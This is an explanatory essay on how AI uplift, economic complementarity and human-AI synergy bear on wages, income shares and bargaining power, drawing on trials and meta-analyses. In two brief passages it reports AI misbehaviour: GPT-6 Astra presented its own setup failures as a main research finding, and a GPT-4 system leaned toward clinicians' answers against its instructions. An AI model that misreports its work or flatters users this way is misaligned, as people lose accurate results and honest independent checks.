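# Complementarity between human and AI cognitive skills, and the value of AI uplift to humans

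## AI uplift, automation and the question of what people still add

AI can help people with cognitive work such as research, writing and programming, and it can also do some of that work on its own. An analyst at a consulting firm might write four short research reports a month by herself, and eight with an AI system that searches the literature, does the calculations and drafts the text, with clients just as satisfied. This should make her more valuable to the firm, but the system keeps improving, and the firm can foresee it writing all eight reports without her. Her value would then depend on what she still adds, and economists and AI researchers disagree widely about how long people will continue to add something.

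The AI in this example can do much more than the chatbots of 2023, which answered one question at a time. OpenAI says its GPT-6 Astra model can research a topic online, draft the summary, analyse scientific data, plot the results and operate ordinary office software. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, told to launch a business, screened 22 ideas and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues of a newsletter for equipment sellers. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out a long series of steps by themselves, now finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks with no human help.

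### Tasks, automation and uplift

A task is a piece of work with a result that someone can check, such as finding the sources for a report or drawing one of its charts. A job consists of many tasks. Automation means AI carries out a task with no human taking part. Augmentation means a person performs better with AI than without it.

Automating some of an analyst's tasks also augments the analyst, though people often treat automation and augmentation as rivals. When AI does the literature search and the charts, the analyst gets through more reports. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports a small example from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the progress of AI. Its staff used to make their basic charts themselves. Fable 5.1 now gets such a chart right on the first try most of the time, so the group has partly automated that step, while the rest of the job remains.

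AI uplift is the gain in what a person can do with AI compared with what the same person can do without it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, express it as a ratio:

U = (performance of the person with AI) ÷ (performance of the person alone)

For the analyst, U = 8 ÷ 4 = 2. The ratio was proposed to measure how far AI helps people do harm, but it applies to any kind of work. It has no finite value when the person could do nothing alone, because the denominator is then zero. This would happen if the analyst could not program but built an interactive data tool with AI. The experience is common enough that *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) collects software developers' accounts of work they can do with AI but could not do before.

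The word "uplift" has several other senses in the literature, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists some of them. The research organisation RAND uses it for any increase in human performance that comes from access to AI, which is close to the sense here. The UK's AI safety institute uses it for help that AI might give to people with harmful aims. OpenAI, which rarely uses the term, means the improvement of one model version over another, with no human in the comparison.

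Uplift compares how well people perform with AI and without it. It leaves out how well the AI performs alone, and Vaccaro and colleagues want every uplift experiment to measure that too, because someone who just copies the AI's answer will show a large uplift despite contributing nothing to the answer. To catch such cases, they divide the joint performance of person and AI by the performance of whichever does better alone. A result above 1 indicates team synergy, meaning that the pair outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone.

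### What the firm would pay

Wages depend on the marginal product of labour, which is the extra output from one more unit of human work. The uplift ratio does not measure this. In a competitive market, the marginal product sets the wage, because a firm that pays a worker much less than she adds will lose her to a rival, and a firm that pays her more than she adds will lose money.

Some invented numbers make this concrete. Say each report sells for $2,000, clients will buy at most eight a month, and the analyst's office and equipment cost $2,000 a month. Before AI she brought in $8,000, so the firm could pay her up to $6,000. With AI she brings in $16,000. Take off the $2,000 for the office and another $4,000 for the AI, and she is worth up to $10,000, provided that analysts who can do this are hard to find. (If they are plentiful, the firm has the upper hand. Eight reports a month used to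 take two analysts, and now one is enough.)

Now let the AI improve, and leave everything else as it was.

| What the AI can do alone | Analyst alone | Analyst with AI | AI alone | Uplift ratio | Reports lost if she leaves | Most the firm would pay her |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of its drafts is fit to send | 4 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 8 | $10,000 |
| Six of eight drafts are fit to send | 4 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 2 | $2,000 |
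| All eight drafts are fit to send | 4 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0 | $0 |

Her uplift is 2 in every row. Her skill hasn't changed, and an experiment comparing her work with and without AI would find the same uplift each time. But the most the firm would pay her falls from $10,000 to nothing, because her value to the firm is the difference between what the AI produces with her and what it produces without her. The example is crude, particularly because it holds the price of a report fixed, and that price will probably drop too once rival firms run the same software.

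Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, applies the same test to whole industries by asking how far output would fall without the people. Farm output would fall by 100%, since tractors and combine harvesters need someone to run them. Without the machines, it would probably fall by well over 90%. The two losses add up to far more than 100%, as one should expect when people and machines each need the other. The analyst in the top row is in the same position as the farmer, since the firm loses all eight reports without her and four without the AI.

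Her wage can also rise while her part of the proceeds shrinks. The labour share is the part of total income that goes to people for their work. Before AI the analyst received $6,000 of the $8,000 that her reports earned, or 75%. In the top row she receives $10,000 of $16,000, or 62.5%. She is better off, and a larger fraction of the money goes to the owners of the AI and of the office. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds this pattern in a model of a whole economy. Output per worker goes up with more AI under all of the model's assumptions about how AI and labour relate. With the values that its authors consider realistic, the wage goes up too, but more slowly than output, so the labour share falls. If AI is a perfect substitute for labour, the wage itself falls. (How readily one can stand in for the other is what economists measure with the elasticity of substitution.)

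The cost of the AI also matters, and it depends largely on compute, the computing capacity on which AI runs. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) that it reads and $40 per million that it writes (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). Suppose that for one report the system reads 50 million tokens, which is possible because agents go over the same material many times, and writes 2.5 million. Reading would cost $400 and writing $100, for a total of $500 a report, the figure behind the $4,000 a month above. In the bottom row of the table, the analyst could therefore keep her work only by charging less than $500 for a report of the same quality. If the AI had needed $3,000 of compute for each report, its ability to write them alone would not have threatened her work. Some AI researchers do run up bills of that size, spending up to $23,000 a day on coding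 agents, according to Udinmwen.

Compute is also growing much faster than any workforce. The AI computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, describes AI as both capital and "synthetic labor". A firm or investor can own it like a machine, and it does the work of an employee. Earlier machines mostly took over physical effort and left the thinking to people, which made the thinking more valuable.

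### Where the analyst stands in late 2026

Epoch AI has tested something close to the analyst's case. Its researchers gave six leading models 11 tasks from their own work, including short research reports (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received roughly the context a new employee would get, along with a workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt at each task without human help. The best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria Epoch would use to judge an employee's work.

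Hong and colleagues warn against reading this result as two thirds of the way to replacing the employee. Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. The models did well at coding and data analysis but badly where the task required judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented the failures as a main finding about the models under study. A person who knew the field would have caught this quickly, and for now catching such mistakes is a large part of the person's job.

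OpenAI advertises its newer GPT-6.2 models under the heading "professional outputs that match industry standards" in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. They did not meet that standard at Epoch, where Hong (2026) tested six models for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and found that none did work that would pass for an employee's. Her eleven tasks came from one office with exacting habits, so they cannot show how the models would do at consulting firms in general, and a client with lower standards might already be satisfied.

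Mollick's experience with Fable 5.2 was similar but milder. He asked it to rebuild a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. It made a website covering all 35 major works on the reading list, and he found no major errors. He thinks people would have needed months to make it. But the first version was accurate and joyless, and the next was a children's game with bells to ring. Once Mollick pointed out a problem, the AI fixed it in minutes. He could not always tell whether a problem came from the AI's taste or from his own vague instructions.

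So an analyst in late 2026 is somewhere near the top of the table for whole reports and already at the bottom for basic charts.

### From uplift to influence

Many people hope that AI will make individuals more capable, that greater capability will keep them well paid, and that being well paid and needed will keep them powerful. Each of these three claims can hold or fail separately.

There is good evidence that AI uplift raises what a person can do. An early, much-cited study by Erik Brynjolfsson and his colleagues followed more than 5,000 customer support agents, some of whom had an AI assistant that suggested replies during chats. According to Legge (2025), the assistant helped agents resolve 14% more issues per hour, with a gain of 34% among novices and less skilled agents. For software developers, *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* cites one controlled trial in which AI cut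 the time on a task by about 21% and field experiments in which developers completed 26% more tasks. These two figures roughly agree, since someone who needs 21% less time per task can do about 27% more tasks in an hour.

**Uplift raises the value of a person's work only if the person still adds something that AI lacks or cannot supply cheaply.** This condition stops holding between the top and bottom rows of the table, and an uplift study can test it only if it also measures the AI alone. The condition can hold for one task in a job and fail for the next.

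**Valuable work gives people influence only under certain conditions.** Influence here means people's ability to make economic, political and cultural systems respond to their interests. An analyst whom a firm needs can threaten to leave, and a government that depends on taxes from wages has a reason to keep wage earners content. But a well-paid specialist may have no say in how the firm or the state is run, and a few thousand indispensable specialists would not give everyone else much influence. People who hold the gradual disempowerment thesis expect people to lose this influence step by step as AI takes over the roles for which institutions needed them.

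Most of the dispute is about the second link, on which there are three broad positions. The first is that complementarity lasts, at least for some people. In the model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), wages keep rising as AI advances for workers whose labour complements it, but AI lowers the wages of workers it can replace. The second is that complementarity is temporary and will end in one field after another, as it has in chess, where Cotra points out that a human partner no longer helps a computer win more games per dollar. The third is that the extent of complementarity depends on what developers build. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) therefore proposes benchmarks that score AI systems on how well people perform with them, to give developers a reason to build systems that complement people.

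## Three meanings of complementarity

People who argue over whether AI will go on complementing human work often mean different things by "complement". Two meanings come from economics and concern pay. The third comes from experiments in which a person and an AI work on the same problem, and it concerns how well they do together. AI can complement people in one sense and not in the others, so two economists could agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about whether it complements people.

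### Wages, income shares and performance

Economic complements are inputs such that more of one raises the marginal product of the other. Let Y be output, H the amount of human work and A the amount of work that AI does. The marginal product of human work is then the derivative ∂Y/∂H. AI is an economic complement to human work if this derivative goes up when A goes up:

∂²Y/∂H∂A > 0

Economists call the expression on the left a cross-derivative. In a competitive market, a positive cross-derivative therefore means that more AI raises the wage.

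Gross complementarity is about how income is divided between human work and AI, and it depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If the wage rises by 1% relative to the price of AI, firms cut their use of human work relative to AI by about σ percent. According to *Elasticities of Substitution and Complementarity* (Stern, 2008), the economist John Hicks introduced this measure in 1932 to work out how income shares change when the proportions of two inputs change.

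If the amount of AI grows greatly while the number of people stays the same, AI gets cheaper relative to human work. When σ is below 1, AI and human work are gross complements. Firms have little use for extra AI without extra people, so the relative price of AI falls by a larger factor than its quantity rises, and the human share of income goes up. When σ is above 1, they are gross substitutes. Firms find plenty of uses for the extra AI, and the human share goes down. When σ is exactly 1, the shares don't change.

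Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, define team synergy for judgments that are either right or wrong, such as whether a tissue sample shows a disease. A team has synergy if its final decisions are right more often than either the AI's answers or the person's own answers. Synergy does not depend on wages or prices. It also does not depend on the size of the gain, because it is what *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) calls a binary property, which a team either has or lacks.

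### A hundred times more AI

The difference between the two economic meanings is easiest to see with numbers. Economists often use a CES function, short for constant elasticity of substitution, in which σ stays the same however much there is of each input:

G = (H^ρ + A^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

G is the total output of cognitive work. The parameter ρ (rho) is another way of writing σ. It is ½ when σ is 2 and −1 when σ is 0.5. When people and AI are perfect substitutes, σ is infinite, ρ is 1, and the formula becomes G = H + A. Differentiating G with respect to H gives the marginal product of human work, (G/H)^(1/σ). Multiplying this by H and dividing by G gives the share of income that goes to people.

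Suppose human work stays at H = 1 while AI grows from A = 1 to A = 100. With σ = 2, output is (1 + √A)², which rises from 4 to 121. The marginal product of human work is the square root of output, so it rises from 2 to 11. The human share of output falls from 2/4 to 11/121, or from 50% to about 9%. The same steps give the other rows.

| Elasticity σ | Output | Marginal product of human work | Human share of income | Output lost if all people stop work |
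|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 → 0.99 | 0.25 → 0.98 | 50% → 99% | 100% → 100% |
| 2 | 4 → 121 | 2 → 11 | 50% → 9% | 75% → 17% |
| 5 | 2.4 → 103 | 1.2 → 2.5 | 50% → 2.5% | 58% → 3% |
| Perfect substitutes | 2 → 101 | 1 → 1 | 50% → 1% | 50% → 1% |

When the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 2 or 5, people and AI are both economic complements and gross substitutes. As AI increases, the wage rises but the human share of income falls sharply. If people and AI are perfect substitutes, the wage doesn't change.

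Gross complements don't even have the larger wage gain. With σ = 0.5 and one unit of human work, output can never exceed 1, no matter how much AI there is. The wage can therefore rise at most fourfold, and at A = 100 it has already risen 3.9-fold. With σ = 2 the wage has risen 5.5-fold by then and there is no ceiling. (Only the growth within a row means anything here. The starting levels differ because a different σ makes it a different formula. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, argues that for this reason theory alone can't tell us where the wage would end up if σ itself rose.)

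The labour share can fall to zero without wages doing so. *The Future of Work and Capital* (Stiefenhofer, 2025) concludes from a CES function that wages fall to zero as AI capital grows without limit. But in the paper's formula, more AI capital never lowers the marginal product of human work, and only the labour share goes to zero, when σ is above 1.

A gross substitute for human work can still raise wages. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* separates two effects. AI lets a firm make the same output with fewer people, and it makes each person's work more productive at the margin. If σ is again 2 and AI rises from 1 to 2.25, a firm with orders for only 4 units of output can do without three quarters of its human work, since (√0.25 + √2.25)² = 4. A firm that can sell whatever it makes keeps everyone and produces 6.25 units, and the marginal product of human work rises from 2 to 2.5.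 So AI can raise wages across the economy even if a firm with flat sales lays people off.

### When machines and buildings are in fixed supply

None of the wages in the table falls, and this has little to do with the CES formula. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, give a short proof for any production function with two inputs and constant returns to scale, which means that doubling both inputs doubles output. Applied to people and AI, their result is

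∂²Y/∂H∂A = −(A/H) × ∂²Y/∂A²

If each extra unit of AI adds less than the one before, the second derivative on the right is negative, which makes the whole right-hand side positive. If each unit adds the same amount, both sides are zero. So with only two inputs, more AI cannot lower the wage.

A real economy also needs physical capital such as machines, buildings and vehicles. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, model it as a partner to cognitive work, because every machine needs a person or an AI to operate it. Suppose that output is

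Y = K^(1/3) × G^(2/3)

where K is the amount of physical capital, which receives a third of all income, and G is cognitive work as before. Keep K fixed while AI grows a hundredfold.

| Elasticity σ | Wage without physical capital in the model | Wage with fixed physical capital | Human share of total income, with physical capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 3.9 | × 3.1 | 33% → 66% |
| 2 | × 5.5 | × 1.8 | 33% → 6% |
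| 5 | × 2.1 | × 0.6 | 33% → 1.6% |
| Perfect substitutes | × 1 | × 0.27 | 33% → 0.7% |

With perfect substitutes, the wage falls to about 27% of its old level. People are no worse at their work, but cognitive work has become 50 times as plentiful and physical capital has not, so another hour of cognitive work adds much less. At σ = 5, the wage falls by 40%, whereas it doubled without physical capital.

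A few lines of calculus show where the wage switches from rising to falling. Let Y = F(K, G), with constant returns in F and in G. The wage is

w = F_G × G_H

where G_H is the extra cognitive output from a bit more human work, and F_G is what a bit more cognitive output adds to total output. More AI pushes these two in opposite directions:

- **G_H rises**, because people become scarcer relative to AI. If AI grows by 1%, G_H rises by s_A/σ percent, where s_A is AI's share of the income from cognitive work.
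- **F_G falls**, because cognitive work becomes more plentiful relative to physical capital. The same 1% of AI adds s_A percent to G, and each percent added to G lowers F_G by s_K/σ_o percent. Here s_K is physical capital's share of total income, and σ_o is the elasticity of substitution between physical capital and cognitive work.

Adding the two gives the percentage change in the wage for 1% more AI:

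s_A × (1/σ − s_K/σ_o)

This is positive if and only if

**σ < σ_o / s_K**

In the example, σ_o is 1 and s_K is a third, so the threshold is 3, which is why the wage rises at σ = 2 and falls at σ = 5. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, which states the condition in this general form, takes physical capital's share to be 0.33 and gets thresholds of 2.42, 3.03 and 3.64 for σ_o of 0.8, 1 and 1.2. It sets σ at 2, below all three thresholds.

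I would not call σ = 2 safe, though, and neither do the paper's own numbers.

The wage rises at σ = 2 only if σ_o is above roughly 0.67, but the survey evidence the paper cites on substitution between capital and labour centres on 0.4 to 0.6. If σ_o is in that range, the threshold for σ is only 1.2 to 1.8, and AI with a σ of 2 lowers the wage. Those estimates come from older kinds of capital, so they don't establish whether AI would raise or lower the wage.

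The condition also implies that σ alone does not decide whether AI helps workers. Wages can rise in one economy and fall in another that has the same σ but less substitutable machinery. Yet σ is often assumed to be decisive. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti, 2026), for instance, treats it as the pivotal parameter for what cheaper AI does to jobs in Latin America.

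More AI can lower wages even when people and AI are gross complements. Suppose physical capital takes half of all income and σ_o is 0.4, so the threshold is 0.8. If σ is 0.9, people and AI are gross complements, and more AI gives people a larger share of what firms spend on cognitive work. But cognitive work as a whole loses so much value relative to physical capital that the wage falls. The human share of total income must also fall, because more AI raises output, and a rising share of a rising total would mean a rising wage.

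The threshold can also change over time. When σ_o is below 1, as Growiec and colleagues assume in their example, physical capital's share of income, s_K, grows as cognitive work becomes abundant, which lowers the threshold. With σ = 1.2 and σ_o = 0.5, more AI raises the wage until physical capital receives about 42% of income, and lowers it after that. A period of rising wages would then be poor evidence that wages will keep rising.

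All of this holds physical capital fixed, which is reasonable over a few years but much less so over a few decades. If firms in the perfect-substitutes example built 50 times as many machines and buildings, the wage would return to its old level. Caselli and Manning (2019) show in *Robot Arithmetic* that, under assumptions they consider plausible, new technology raises average wages if investment goods get cheaper relative to consumer goods, as they have been doing. Land and other natural resources would still be in limited supply, but Trammell and Korinek put these resources' share of income below 5%. With σ_o = 1, a fixed input with a 5% share makes the threshold 20 instead of 3, so only very close substitutes for human work would lower the wage.

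One complication is that AI needs data centres, and money spent on them can't also go into other machines and buildings. In the baseline of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, 10% more AI raises the wage by about 0.35% if physical capital stays the same. By the formula above, a drop in physical capital of just over 1% would cancel that gain. In the paper's simulation, savers shift money out of physical capital at first, but too little to stop the wage from rising. The other complication is that abundant capital can lead firms to adopt techniques that use less labour (Acemoglu, 2025). The production function then changes, so a result that takes it as given no longer applies.

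### Synergy and pay

Synergy is a much weaker guide to wages than either economic meaning. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 scans to read each month and values each correct reading at $20. A radiologist working alone gets 80% right, so her work is worth $16,000 a month. The hospital then buys a cheap AI system that gets 85% right alone and 90% right with her. The pair has synergy because it is more accurate than either member alone. But she now adds only 50 correct readings a month, raising the total from 850 to 900, and those are worth $1,000. If the AI later reaches 89% alone and 91% with her, there is still synergy, but her contribution falls to $400 a month.

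A higher value per reading would raise all three amounts in proportion, so the radiologist would still lose the same percentage. She might avoid the loss if the hospital had many more scans waiting, or if she had other work that only she could do, but neither condition is related to synergy. Similarly, *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) found that people with AI did about 10% better than the better of the two alone, but that result by itself doesn't show what anyone would earn.

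Synergy can also end as AI improves. In the model from *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), synergy is possible only if AI becomes good enough to help a person before it becomes good enough to replace her. Once AI can replace her, she adds nothing to it on that task.

She may still have a job. Suppose an AI reviews contracts better than any lawyer, and a lawyer working with it only slows it down. Compute is scarce, and the firm has enough to review only 60 of the 100 contracts clients bring in each day, so it pays lawyers to review the other 40. There is no synergy in this case. There is also no economic complementarity, because compute for another 20 contracts would leave less work for the lawyers and lower their pay. A well-paid job in an industry that uses a lot of AI is therefore weak evidence of complementarity in any of the three senses.

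Both kinds of economic complementarity can also exist without synergy. Suppose an AI draws wiring plans that no electrician can improve. At drawing plans, an electrician and the AI together do no better than the AI alone. But the plans are useless without someone to install the wiring, so an abundance of cheap plans makes electricians' time more valuable and gives them a larger share of the income. The pair does have synergy at the larger task of wiring a house, since the AI alone could not wire one, so a claim of synergy depends on how the task is defined.

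### Living standards and bargaining power

For living standards, economic complementarity matters most, because it determines whether more AI raises the wage. The human share of total income matters much less. If σ = 2, physical capital is fixed, and AI grows ten-thousandfold instead of a hundredfold, the wage rises to 3.7 times its old level while the human share falls from 33% to under 1%. Workers could then buy far more than before, though the owners of AI might outbid them for things in fixed supply, such as housing in the best locations.

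Wages can even reach their highest level as the labour share falls. *Resolving the Automation Paradox* derives the labour share that maximises wages for a given amount of capital per worker. When the share is above that level, further automation raises wages while lowering the share. The paper estimates that the United States and eleven other industrialised countries are all above it. The result also implies that further automation lowers wages once the share falls below that level.

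Bargaining power depends more on gross complementarity. One worker who quits reduces output only by her marginal product, which is large if the wage is high. Workers as a group can threaten a larger loss, shown in the last column of the first table. With σ = 2 and little AI, output falls by 75% if everyone stops work. With a hundred times more AI, it falls by only 17%, even though the wage is 5.5 times as high. Stern notes that neither input is essential when σ is above 1, meaning that production can continue if either one is missing. When σ is below 1, output falls to zero without people, however much AI there is.

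The labour share also matters because people own labour far more equally than capital. Everyone has exactly one brain, as Growiec and colleagues point out. In the United States, the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 when one person has everything, is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. As the labour share shrinks, a larger share of income goes to a smaller group, and wages gradually stop being most people's main source of income. Trammell expects most people would then live on investments or redistribution. He thinks redistribution could become more generous, since taxing robots wouldn't reduce how much they work. But people who depend on redistribution would have little they could withhold in response if a government decided to cut it.

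Gross complementarity doesn't guarantee bargaining power either. In the σ = 0.5 row, people receive 99% of the income and nothing gets made without them, but an employer can still replace any one worker with another. Workers could use their position only if they could stop work collectively.

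## When a person with AI does better than AI alone

Suppose an AI system answers 100 questions and gets 90 right. A person reviews its answers and changes any she disagrees with. She can raise the score only by fixing the 10 wrong answers, but she can lower it by changing any of the 90 right ones. If she fixes 4 errors and spoils 6 right answers, the final score is 88. That is much better than the 75 she might have scored alone, but slightly worse than the AI's 90.

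To put this generally, let a be the AI's accuracy, f the fraction of its errors that she fixes, and s the fraction of its right answers that she spoils. The accuracy of the pair is

T = a + (1 − a) × f − a × s

which is higher than the AI's own accuracy if and only if

f / s > a / (1 − a)

When the AI is right 90% of the time, the right-hand side is 9, so she has to be more than nine times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. When the AI is right 99% of the time, she has to be more than 99 times as likely. The table shows what this means for someone who always fixes 40% of the errors.

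| AI's accuracy | Errors per 1,000 answers | Errors she fixes | Share of right answers she can spoil before the pair falls behind the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 300 | 120 | 17% |
| 80% | 200 | 80 | 10% |
| 90% | 100 | 40 | 4.4% |
| 95% | 50 | 20 | 2.1% |
| 99% | 10 | 4 | 0.4% |

A person who changes 5% of an AI's right answers to wrong ones can still raise the accuracy of an AI that is right 80% of the time, but lower the accuracy of one that is right 90% of the time. Even if her judgment is equally good in both cases, the better AI leaves her fewer errors to fix and more right answers to spoil.

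Campagner and colleagues prove a version of this for yes-or-no judgments. They assume that when the person and the AI agree, their shared answer is the final decision, so only disagreements matter. The pair then has synergy if and only if the person is right more than half the time when the final decision sides with her against the AI, and the AI is right more than half the time when the decision sides with it against her. If the AI is more accurate overall, the first condition guarantees the second, so the pair has synergy exactly when the person is right more than half the time she overrules the AI.

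Peng and colleagues proved that a rule for combining two judgments cannot in general produce synergy if it uses only each judge's overall accuracy, and Campagner and colleagues build on this theorem. Say the AI is right 90% of the time and the person 80%. Siding with the AI in every disagreement gives 90% accuracy, siding with the person gives 80%, and tossing a coin gives 85%. No mixture of these gets above 90%. To do better, someone has to know something about the particular case, such as how sure the person is or whether the AI has misread the question.

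### Seven clinical studies

Campagner and colleagues tested their conditions on seven medical studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then made a final decision. The last two columns below come from adding up their counts.

| Study | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI | AI errors fixed | Right AI answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 203 | 249 |
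| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 72 | 102 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 55 | 25 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 414 | 702 |
| Endoscopy, small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 339 | 360 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 546 | 360 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 1,199 | 424 |

Clinicians and the AI had synergy in only the three studies where clinicians alone were more accurate than the AI. Campagner and colleagues call the pattern in the other four a "dominance trap" and suggest that people stop correcting an AI when it is much stronger.

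Their own counts suggest that clinicians in the four studies without synergy overruled the AI too often, which is nearly the opposite of a trap that makes people passive. Clinicians who were right when the AI was wrong kept their answer 85% to 91% of the time, but those who were wrong when the AI was right switched to its answer only 16% to 41% of the time. In the knee study, clinicians saw the AI's correct diagnosis next to their own wrong one 284 times and changed their minds 46 times.

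Clinicians accepted 81% of the AI's valid corrections in the X-ray study and 77% in the colorectal study, far more than in the other five studies. Only these two studies used a real AI tool. The others simulated one, and clinicians may have had less reason to trust it.

### What 420 papers show

The largest body of evidence comes from *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a meta-analysis of experiments in which people worked with generative AI. AI agents did almost all of the work on the meta-analysis, under rules the researchers had registered in advance. The agents screened 15,495 records, read the 2,403 papers that looked relevant, and took 1,955 results from the 420 that qualified.

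This meta-analysis uses a common unit, Hedges' g, to compare experiments that measure different things. Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread), with a small correction for small samples. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, g = 0.5 is a gain of 5 points.

People with AI did better than people alone, with g = 0.53. But they did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, with g = −0.35. On the test just described, these would be a gain of about 5 points over unaided people and a loss of 3.5 against the better of the two. Only 171 of the 1,955 results bear on the second comparison, because the rest didn't include a test of the AI by itself. So we can't tell from most of the research on working with AI whether the people added anything.

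The same three researchers published a conventional meta-analysis in 2024, mostly of older, non-generative systems. It found g = 0.64 against people alone and −0.23 against the better of person or AI alone. Hardly any study appears in both meta-analyses, so their agreement is fairly strong evidence that the pattern is real. The change from −0.23 to −0.35 is weak evidence that the shortfall is growing, because the new estimate's 95% confidence interval (−0.52 to −0.18) includes the old estimate.

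The average of −0.35 is also a poor guide to any particular workplace. The researchers estimate that about 94% of the variation among the synergy results reflects real differences between experiments, and the rest is chance. In the 2024 data, the most important difference was whether the people or the AI performed better alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the combination beat people alone by 0.46 when they outperformed the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI outperformed people. The seven clinical studies showed the same pattern.

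*AutoAnalysis* also found more synergy where people and AI handled different parts of a task than where they worked on the same part. This makes sense, because someone who does only her own part can't spoil the AI's right answers on the other. The finding is only a correlation, though, and researchers may tend to divide the work in tasks that are easy to divide.

The meta-analysis has some other weaknesses. It includes only peer-reviewed papers in English, and peer review is slow, so many of the AI systems in it were probably out of date by the time it appeared in October 2026. The agents may have misread some papers, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 at each stage. The baseline is the better of two noisy averages, which makes it look slightly too good and would exaggerate the shortfall a little.

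### Physicians and AI on the same cases

Medicine has some of the clearest experiments, because several of them score physicians, AI, and physicians with AI on the same cases. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians with GPT-4 had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, barely above the 74% for physicians without it and well below the 92% for GPT-4 alone.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested a way to improve how clinicians work with AI. A customised version of GPT-4 gave its own diagnosis, compared it with the clinician's, and wrote a synthesis of where the two agreed and disagreed. In a randomised trial with 70 US physicians, those with conventional resources scored 75%. Those with AI scored 85% if it gave its opinion first and 82% if it gave its opinion second. The AI alone scored 87% according to the paper's results section and 90% according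 to its abstract. Neither AI-assisted group's score differed significantly from that of the AI alone.

So the physicians closed most of the gap with the AI but didn't surpass it. The trial scored only 30 of the AI's own answers, so it could easily have missed a difference of a few points in either direction. When the clinician went first, the AI also seemed to lean towards the clinician's answers, even though it was instructed to analyse the case independently, which would make it much less useful for catching errors.

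A trial on treating patients, rather than diagnosing them, had a similar result. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and they did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer questions about skin conditions, first alone and then with CORA, an AI system that searches medical guidelines and textbooks and cites its sources. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with CORA, but the paper's counts imply that CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The physicians corrected 31 of its 92 errors (34%) but answered wrongly in 67 of the 644 decisions it got right (10%). They were therefore about three times as likely to correct an error as to spoil a right answer.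 They needed to be seven times as likely for their accuracy to equal CORA's, because CORA was right seven times as often as it was wrong.

To reach that ratio, a physician needs some way to tell CORA's wrong answers from its right ones. Its citations looked promising, because when most of the physicians who rated a question thought that at least one source supported CORA's answer, it was right 93% of the time, compared with 66% otherwise. Apparent support helped physicians accept good advice, but it also led them to accept bad advice. When CORA was wrong and a source seemed to support its answer, physicians who had been right to begin with kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when no source seemed to support it.

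CORA ran on Llama 4 Scout in this experiment. With GPT-5, it answered 93% of a larger set of similar questions correctly. To improve on that accuracy, the physicians would need to be more than 13 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to change a right one to a wrong one.

These trials probably understate what physicians contribute in practice. Each case reached the AI as a finished description that included the history, examination and test results. Somebody had to talk to the patient, decide what to examine and choose what to write down. An AI without that help would do badly at the larger task of diagnosing a patient from scratch.

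### Where people with AI have come out ahead

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* found a gain of about 10% in an experiment where 69 participants managed the stock of a product in a computer game. They did best when the AI recommended each order and explained its reasoning, and they made the final decision. They helped partly by noticing things the AI had missed. For one product, some orders never arrived. The AI sometimes kept counting the lost goods as on their way and ordered too little, and people saw the problem and ordered more.

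An average gain like this can arise even if no individual has synergy with the AI. Suppose the AI scores 80, and half of the people would score 70 alone and the other half 90. If the weaker half copy the AI and the stronger half ignore it, the average with AI is 85. That is higher than the 80 that both the AI and the average person score alone, but no individual has beaten both the AI and their own solo score.

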